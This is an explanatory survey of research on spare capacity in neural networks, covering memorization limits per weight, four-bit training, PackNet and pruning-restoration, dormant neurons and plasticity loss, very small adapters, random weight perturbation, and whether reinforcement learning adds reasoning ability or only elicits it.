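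memorized bits = N × S × log₂V − Σ(−log₂ p(x))

Here N is the number of strings, S their length, V the vocabulary size and p(x) the probability the trained model gives to string x. As the researchers added strings, the number of bits the model held rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights never held more than about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the additional bits stored nothing.

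These estimates vary between experiments. The 3.6 figure is a lower bound, because training may miss a better way of packing the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of two to four bits for factual knowledge, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.8 bits in a similar test on random labels with a different family of transformers.

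If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight is right, a model with 8 billion weights can memorize 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its file takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than four times what the model can memorize, and 4 gigabytes at four bits, only slightly more than it can memorize. This probably helps explain why so many bits are easy to drop.

The surplus bits lie within each weight, in digits finer than training uses, so they don't show that three quarters of the network is empty. A network could be storing all it can and need every one of its weights. Stored knowledge can also be lost even when the compressed file is large enough to hold it. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models to eight bits per weight, the models lost no stored knowledge. At four bits, the stored knowledge fell from two bits per weight to 0.7, although four bits are in principle more than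 enough to hold two.

A limit on memorized data is also not a limit on skill. A model that has learned to add can solve countless problems it has never seen, and Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude such general knowledge from their count. In their example, a Llama model with 8 billion weights was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times what it could memorize by their estimate, so it must have discarded almost all the detail. In their experiments on real text, models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn more general patterns. A model whose memory is full may therefore still improve by replacing memorized details with general rules. Likewise, gigabytes of unfilled storage would not indicate which skills a model could acquire, let alone which it already has.

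### Training in four bits from the start

If the extra bits matter so little, developers should be able to train without them, and they can do so in two ways. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with rounded ones. Google used this method for the compressed Gemma 4 models, but it doesn't make training cheaper. Low-precision training also rounds the other numbers in the computation, so chips can do the arithmetic faster.

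Kumar and colleagues found that low-precision training acts as if it shrank the network. A model with N weights trained at P bits throughout performs like one with

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³

weights, where γ is a fitted constant. The cube appears because the weights, the activations and the stored results of attention each take a share of the loss. They estimated that seven or eight bits make the best use of a computing budget whatever its size, and that going below four would require a model more than four times larger.

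Four-bit training has since worked better than that might suggest. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a four-bit format that its newer chips support. Throughout training, the loss stayed close to that of the same model trained in eight bits. The two models scored about the same on most tests, but the four-bit model was slightly worse at coding.

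Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared improved versions of the method with 16-bit training over a trillion tokens. Their best version's final loss was less than 1.2% higher than that of 16-bit training in a model with 8 billion weights, and less than 0.81% higher in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. In both models, the last 15% of layers stayed at 16 bits. When they trained every layer of the smaller model in four bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Deep layers are often the easiest to delete from a finished language model, so a layer that can be removed after training may still need higher precision during training.

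The remaining gap may not close with more data. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which must be rounded to a whole number, so the best available value is 0. Training keeps an unrounded copy of the weight and nudges it upward whenever the rounded value is 0, until the copy passes 0.5 and rounds to 1. The next nudge is three times as large and moves the copy back below 0.5. The rounded weight therefore spends a quarter of its time at 1, and its average squared error is three times what it would be at a constant 0. Smaller nudges slow the cycle down without changing these proportions.

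Kim and colleagues added a term for this persistent error to the earlier formulas and predicted the loss of held-out training runs more accurately. Their formula implies that the best precision rises with the computing budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found it to be constant. Their models had at most 910 million weights, so the prediction for much larger runs is an extrapolation. If it holds, the finer digits of a weight matter more as training gets longer, and the next model may lose performance at four bits even if today's does not.

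## Training new skills into freed or idle weights

Researchers have tested for spare capacity by retraining removable weights on new tasks and measuring what the network learns. Image classifiers have learned several new tasks this way with a small loss of accuracy. But idle neurons can also be a symptom of a network that has become worse at learning, and researchers cannot distinguish this from spare capacity with a pruning test.

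### Four tasks in one network

Training a network on a new task usually changes weights that its old tasks depend on, so it loses old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, avoided it by confining each new task to weights that pruning had freed. They started with a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and followed these steps:

1. Delete the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in every layer, and retrain the rest on ImageNet.
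2. Freeze the surviving weights permanently.
3. Train the deleted weights, starting from zero, on a new task. The frozen weights stay active, so the new task can use what they compute.
4. Delete the smallest 75% of the weights just trained, retrain the remaining quarter on the same task, and freeze them too.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next task.

The network has about 134 million weights below its output layer. If ImageNet uses half of them, 67 million are free. The first new task uses about 17 million of these, the second uses 13 million, and 37 million remain for the third. A stored mask records which weights each task uses. When the network runs an old task, the mask switches off everything added later, so the old task's accuracy cannot change. However, someone has to tell the network which task to run, and it can do only one at a time.

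Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks: telling apart 200 kinds of bird, 196 kinds of car and 102 kinds of flower. The table gives error rates averaged over every possible order of adding the tasks.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, 50% freed at first | PackNet, 75% freed at first | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 29.33% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 25.72% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
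| Cars | 56.42% | 18.08% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 10.09% | 9.75% | 8.65% |

The combined network takes up 595 megabytes, while four separate ones take up 2,173. This is direct evidence of spare capacity, since the network learned new tasks without gaining weights and kept nearly all of its old skill. But freeing 75% of the weights added 2.45 percentage points to the ImageNet error, about as much as the largest remaining gap on a new task. The spare capacity also shrank as the network learned more tasks. The error on cars was 16.00% when cars came first, 18.34% when they came second and 19.91% when they came third.

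The method also worked for a large task and for a compact network. A VGG-16 with 75% of its weights freed learned to classify 1.8 million photos of places with an error of 46.99%, compared with 46.35% for a separate network. Freeing half of DenseNet-121's 8.6 million weights raised its ImageNet error by 0.04 points, and the network then learned the three smaller tasks with errors within 2.4 points of those of separate networks.

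The location of freed weights matters as well as their number. When Mallya and Lazebnik deleted whole filters (groups of weights that respond to one pattern) instead of single weights, they could remove only about 30% of the filters before ImageNet accuracy suffered badly. Nearly all of these came from the oversized layers near the output. The network then learned to classify cars with an error of 34.78%, more than twice the error with single-weight pruning, because the new task needed changes in the earlier layers. The share of weights an engineer can delete is therefore a poor measure of how much the network could learn with them.

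*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) prunes the changes that fine-tuning made instead of the model itself, which returns some weights to their pretrained values.

### Restoring deleted weights to the same task

Some of the researchers who had pruned AlexNet also tried restoring a network's deleted weights. In *DSD*, Han, Mao and colleagues (2016) described training in three stages: dense, sparse and dense. They trained an image classifier as usual, deleted the smallest 30% of the weights in every layer but the first, and retrained the rest. Then they restored the deleted weights at zero and trained the whole network again at a lower learning rate. As a control, they trained the original network for the same number of extra passes through the data without pruning it.

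| Network | Original error | After extra training only | After the sparse stage | After restoring the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.14% | 30.20% | 30.58% | 30.02% |
| VGG-16 | 31.50% | 29.33% | 28.19% | 27.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.43% | 30.04% | 30.15% | 29.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.01% | 23.58% | 23.55% | 22.89% |

The final networks were the same size as the originals but made fewer errors, so the original training had not made full use of the weights. Extra training explained part of the improvement. Pruning and restoring weights accounted for about a sixth of it in GoogLeNet and more than two thirds in ResNet-18.

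Even those shares may be too high, because the control runs in the table had less chance to improve. Their learning rates were at least ten times lower than those of the runs with pruning. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used identical learning rates and repeated each procedure 16 times. The average error fell from 8.26% to 7.97% with extra training alone and to 7.89% with pruning and restoring. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.08 percentage points.

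Denkin and colleagues pruned an image classifier with 27.8 million weights until its accuracy began to fail, then rewrote it once as a smaller network with 10 million weights. With Squeeze-Release, which restores and retrains the pruned positions before each new round, they reduced it to 1.88 million. Accuracy was about the same, at 90.3% compared with 90.8%, but the procedure took over 30 times as long.

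Pruning without restoration had to stop after about four cycles, while Squeeze-Release was still running at the 100-cycle limit. Denkin and colleagues infer that training put the restored positions to use. That is plausible, but the comparison runs also left out the rewriting between cycles and received far less training, so restoration may not explain the whole difference. Squeeze-Release made the network more efficient but did not make it more capable.

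### Neurons that stop learning

Reinforcement learning can produce idle neurons that are a sign of trouble. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that learn to play Atari games by predicting the future score from each possible move. They gave every neuron a score:

s = (neuron's average absolute output) / (average of the same quantity across its layer)

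A neuron is dormant if s is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, only neurons that never activate count as dormant. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily as the programs trained.

Dormant neurons seem to accumulate mainly because the training targets keep changing. A game-playing network learns partly from its own predictions, which change as it improves. To test this explanation, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell during training with fixed labels, but rose when the researchers periodically reshuffled the labels, with a jump at each reshuffle.

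Deleting the dormant neurons during training did not affect the game scores, so by the usual test they were redundant. But when Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a strong player, its performance got worse over time. A new network with random weights kept improving on the same task.

The small network with hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ shows how a neuron can get stuck. Add a third neuron:

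h₃ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 6h₂ + vh₃

If the inputs are always positive, h₃ is always zero. Training adjusts the outgoing weight v in proportion to h₃, so v never changes. The incoming weights don't change either, because small adjustments to them leave h₃ at zero. The neuron can be removed, but ordinary training on such inputs cannot make it useful.

ReDo, the remedy from Sokar and colleagues, gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Suppose the new incoming weights are −1 and 1. For the inputs 3 and 5, h₃ is now 2, but the output is still 8 because the outgoing weight v is zero. If the correct output is 20, half the squared error changes with v at a rate of (8 − 20) × 2 = −24. A gradient descent step with a step size of 0.01 therefore raises v to 0.24, and further training can move it toward 6, the value that gives the correct output.

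Across 17 Atari games, ReDo reduced the number of dormant neurons and raised scores. Resetting randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse. Making the layers two or four times wider helped much less than ReDo did, and training still left about the same percentage of neurons dormant.

### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found the same weakness outside games. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a network with no hidden layers, although the tasks had not become harder.

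In another experiment, a network learned five CIFAR-100 classes, then five more at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was five percentage points less accurate by the time it had all 100. Most of the neurons in a network controlling a simulated ant also became dormant, and the ant eventually failed to walk even when the conditions stayed the same.

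Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the least useful neurons a few at a time. It measures usefulness by a running average of the neuron's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. In the CIFAR-100 network, it replaced roughly one of the 512 neurons in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A penalty on large weights also helped in many cases, so dormancy is probably not the whole problem. They also found that the weights in failing networks had grown and the neurons had become too similar to one another.

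Training can still change the surplus weights and neurons in a healthy network, whereas a dormant neuron receives almost no training signal. The weights that Mallya and Lazebnik freed mostly connected neurons that still responded to pictures, and the cloned neurons in wide classifiers are also active. Only further training, preferably with a fresh network for comparison, can distinguish this usable surplus from dormant neurons. PackNet passed such a test for up to three added tasks, but Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear over so few.

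Counting dormant neurons can't reliably replace that test. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. In a 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the neurons in one layer were dormant. But a 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity, even though its share of dormant neurons stopped rising early on.

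Larger models lasted longer. The number of five-billion-token training blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights outside the table that turns tokens into vectors. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolated to 1 billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was small in the larger models tested, which at first learned Vietnamese faster thanks to the other languages. Smaller models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

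### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

A model that has seen too little data for its size has room to learn more, but very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on several standard tests. The researchers did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

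They traced the harm to models' growing sensitivity to weight changes. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those pretrained for longer suffered more damage. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighed the benefit of longer pretraining.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that a lack of room for new knowledge can't fully explain why a network loses old knowledge during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of the same model at different learning rates until each reached the same loss on the new data. The copies trained at lower learning rates kept more of their old abilities, although all the copies had the same number of weights.

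Rofin and colleagues attribute the growing sensitivity to the falling learning rate and sharper curvature, the same factors that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had linked to rounding damage. Consistent with this, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that a training method that favors flatter regions of the loss delayed the harm in 60-million-weight models.

Other pretraining choices also affect how well a model learns later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay. For a 1-billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. A model with a better pretraining score may therefore gain less from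 further training than another model of the same size.

### How quickly spare capacity fills

Restored weights, like the copied neurons in a widened network, add nothing until training changes them. PackNet and dense-sparse-dense training restore pruned weights at zero, and ReDo leaves the network's output unchanged when it resets a neuron that never activates. All the improvement therefore comes from further training, which requires data and computation. The same was true of the large, undertrained models of 2021 and of the fixes for the curse of depth, which needed new pretraining runs.

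How much training a network needs depends on what it has already learned. After ten passes through the photos of places, PackNet came close to a separate network that had trained for 60 to 90 passes. Learning cars took 20 passes through about 8,000 photos, plus ten more after pruning. The error was 17.84% even when the cars task kept only 5% of the network's weights. These small training runs were enough because the frozen weights already computed much of what the new tasks required. For flowers, training only a new output layer brought the error down to 20.50%, and training the freed weights roughly halved it.

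## Abilities brought out by very small changes to the weights

PackNet used millions of freed weights to learn each new task. Researchers have since raised language models' test scores by training as few as 13 numbers, by adding random noise to the weights, or by adding one fixed vector to each layer. A large gain from such a small change is evidence of latent capability, but answer formats, prompts and memorized test questions also affect scores, so part of the gain may not reflect ability.

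### Adapters and checkable answers

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a trained model and learns a small correction to each of its weight matrices, the tables of weights that turn one vector into the next. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted version is

W′ = W + AB

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, but a correction of rank 1 has only 8,192.

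Developers can train an adapter by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict every token of worked solutions. The alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A popular algorithm called GRPO then compares the attempts at the same problem:

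advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four attempts is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each failure's is −0.58. If all four fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO can therefore directly reinforce only solutions that the model already writes occasionally, although practice on some problems may help with others.

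### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, an adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million trained numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below that with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Morris and colleagues used the top two patterns. Each P is a fixed random two-by-two matrix that mixes these patterns, and training changes only the coefficients v. All the layers can share the same coefficients, so a whole model can have as few as one trained number.

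Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 76% to 91% when only 13 coefficients were trained, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120. At 16 bits each, 13 coefficients take 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to what the adapter has to learn. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which records whether the answer was correct. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it is wording that doesn't affect correctness. An adapter that must imitate this wording soon runs out of capacity.

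The starting score of 76% needs caution. In a second experiment, which used a different training set and evaluation setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

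The setup alone therefore added 12 points on GSM8K, most of the 15-point gain from training 13 coefficients in the first experiment. The gains on harder tests are more impressive, since training 13 coefficients produced two thirds of the average improvement from training every weight. But the first and last rows come from another team's paper, so small differences in setup may affect this comparison too.

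Larger models needed fewer coefficients. With 16 coefficients, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model achieved only 29% of the improvement from full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many coefficients as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models and found an even sharper contrast. With four coefficients or fewer, base models (models with pretraining only) from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 with four coefficients and 16.9 with 256, compared with 28.5 for an ordinary adapter with 81 million trained numbers. The Instruct version, which had already been through reinforcement learning, gained only 2.9 points with an ordinary adapter. Morris and colleagues report that full training raises the Instruct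 model's MATH-500 score by 13.6 points. The two teams' starting scores for this model clearly differ, and some of the 13.6-point gain probably comes from how the model was tested before this training.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. The small size of the update fits this explanation, since 26 bytes could hardly hold the knowledge needed for arithmetic but might be enough to make a model work more carefully.

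### Random changes that improve a model

If a tiny adjustment is enough, trial and error might find one. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and tested the result. They define solution density as the probability that such a change raises the model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights, and ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. If 50 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least five points higher than the original, the density for a margin of five points is 5%.

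Density rose steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Noise that improved a copy on one task tended to hurt it on others. Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which tests thousands of noisy copies on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new problem by vote. With equal computation for training, it matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most of their comparisons.

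Much of that success comes from the voting, which requires running the model 50 times per question. The best single copy did substantially worse. When Gan and Isola used voting with models trained by other methods, those models improved too, reaching about 79% on Countdown, a number puzzle.

Choosing the best of 5,000 randomly altered copies of a network takes about 12 bits of information, and choosing the best 50 takes about 400 bits (50 bytes). That is far less than it takes to specify a mask that turns a random network into an image classifier, so most of the learning must already be in the pretrained weights. As a check, Gan and Isola tried RandOpt on networks without pretraining, and performance stayed near zero at every size.

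Some of the improvement from adding noise to the weights came from better formatting. RandOpt brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7% on GSM8K under a strict answer checker. Problems the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly contributed 19.0 points, and problems it had answered wrongly contributed 12.3. Another 0.7% of the problems went from right to wrong. In another evaluation from the same paper, the model started at 79.8% and rose by only 7.3 points, so the share due to formatting depends on the checker. Some of the newly solved problems may also be due more to voting than to the noise. With these reservations, a gain of around ten points in actual problem solving is plausible.

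The gains level off for the largest models and the largest numbers of guesses. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require moving farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions might again be rare. Their results show that some improvements lie close to the pretrained weights, but not how much a model could gain from searching there.

A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that varied pretraining creates these conditions by giving a network several behaviors, so that a small change to the weights is enough to favor one of them. They trained a network to continue curves, made 1,000 copies with random noise added to the weights, and tested the copies on a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise barely affected the predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies produced many different continuations, and some fitted the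 line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, and noise could not improve it.

Gan and Isola connect this with earlier research on intrinsic dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of random directions in which training must be able to move the weights to reach good performance. The number is often surprisingly small for fine-tuning a pretrained language model. If a task depends on only a few independent changes, and a great many combinations of weights can produce each one, a random step has a fair chance of including a useful change.

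### The same push for every question

A more controlled way to tell whether fine-tuning adds ability is to prevent it from treating one question differently from another. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, began with trained LoRA adapters and measured how they changed the model's internal vectors. For an input x, they split the change in each layer into two parts:

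h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = average change over all inputs + remainder specific to x

Across 18 models and 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average change made up 83% of the total change, measured by squared size. An adapter reduced to its average effect kept 85% of its improvement, and one with the average removed kept 61%, so either part alone could produce much of the gain.

Gröger and colleagues then trained a "shift adapter", which adds one learned vector to the residual stream in each layer. Each layer's vector is the same for every question and token. The shift adapter's average accuracy was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a LoRA adapter of rank 8, 0.718 for training all the weights and 0.620 for the unadapted models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trained numbers and the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million.

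Because the push is the same for every question, the frozen model must compute any difference between its answers to two questions. The researchers conclude that the model already has the expertise and only needs to be put into a state where it uses that expertise. They call this the potentiality principle, after Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it.

To test the limits of the principle, they taught models rules that pretraining could not have supplied: an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table matching words to answers. The average part of a LoRA adapter kept 74% of the gain on these tasks, the lowest share of any type of task, compared with 92% on simple operations the model could already do, such as repeating the last word of the input.

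Still, 74% is high for rules the model had never seen. A shift adapter trained directly on these rules did as well as LoRA, apparently by storing the table in its vectors for the model to look up. At 16 bits each, 40,000 numbers hold 80 kilobytes, about 3,000 times as much as the 13 coefficients of Morris and colleagues. A constant shift can therefore add some new information, and its success alone does not prove that the ability was already there. Gröger and colleagues treat an ability as already present only if the gain extends to inputs outside the training data.

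Testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, shows when such abilities form. After only 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions, adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until 105 billion tokens into pretraining.

An experiment with 42 writing systems, such as Thai script, distinguishes bringing out an ability from teaching one. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA adapter could make the model write in at least 40 of them, but a shift adapter could do so for only seven or eight. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. LoRA could teach the model to use a script before pretraining had done so, whereas the shift adapter's constant push worked only once the ability had formed.

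The principle may also explain why random noise works. For nine behaviors, Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could scale or rotate a trained push before it lost its effect. They then repeated Gan and Isola's random search. The search found no improved copies for the quarter of cases with the least room for error, but succeeded in 17% of cases in the quarter with the most.

In one case, a vector difference taken from a small model improved a larger one. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal vectors of Qwen3-4B before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into a finished one. They translated the difference into the vector space of Qwen3-14B-Base and added it while that model answered questions. Its score on a math test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, higher than the 67.8% scored by the post-trained version of the same model. They did not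 train the larger model, but they used separate questions to tune settings such as the strength of the added vector. They found that success depended on what the receiving model had learned in pretraining.

### Added ability or likelier answers?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use existing ones. The usual test is to give the model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

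pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So a base model that rarely gives the right answer in a single attempt may still be able to produce it over many attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution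 with valid reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes models find good solutions more efficiently but does not teach them new ways to reason.

Later studies mostly support this for typical training runs. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. He divided each gain into finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often when finished, and solving problems the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. These newly solved problems, minus those lost in the same way, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing on time accounted for 82% of the change. Yang also found 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, but just 3.5% of these cases held up when he repeated the attempts or read the solutions.

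Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-weight OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Its score on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems it could solve from the start, but the rise to 96.9% could reflect either new ability or a better chance of solving problems it had narrowly missed.

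The opposing studies argue that total scores hide what the model learns. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a base model cannot solve in 256 attempts become solvable during training, but a larger number become unsolvable, so the total falls. Training only on the hardest problems raised the 256-attempt score above the base model's on difficult tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the apparent limit to the standard method, in which the model has nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails. It proposes training on a planned sequence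 of problems.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained a small network to recognize digits, showing it some much more often than others, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits narrowed the range of pictures the network could classify in repeated attempts. Using the rare digits instead widened the range at first, but longer training made the network forget the common ones. When the pretraining was more uneven, fewer weights changed during reinforcement learning and the rare digits took longer to learn.

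Language models trained by reinforcement learning also stayed close to their pretrained versions. Nguyen and colleagues could often predict a trained model's outputs by assuming that each weight change had a proportional effect on them. This may explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights almost unchanged. On this account, reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills in subjects that pretraining covered well, but can add skills in unfamiliar subjects if it continues long enough.

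The disagreement also depends on how rarely a model can solve a problem and still count as having the ability. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so failing all 256 does not prove that the ability was missing. But Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Selecting one good attempt out of 256 takes eight bits of information, while finding a proof among random tokens takes about as much information as writing it, so only the first kind of success is a reasonable sign of latent capability. By that standard, much of what reinforcement learning does on familiar math is elicit abilities the model already had, though the studies of hard problems suggest that it can also teach new ones.

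### Random rewards and leaked test questions

Some models improve even when the rewards don't depend on their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are right, so this looks like very strong evidence of latent capability. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

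One explanation is that training amplifies habits the model already has. Qwen often solves math problems by writing code, which tends to give better answers. According to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter article by one of Shao's co-authors, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

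Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, but random ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links most of the improvement to memorized questions, but attributes a small gain on the newer test to habits such as laying out solutions in a more standard way.

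The starting score can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat formatting sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the score it gets without that formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Recovering a score that a better prompt would have given is still elicitation, but it reveals no ability that a competent tester would have missed. Retrieving memorized answers is even weaker evidence of mathematical skill.

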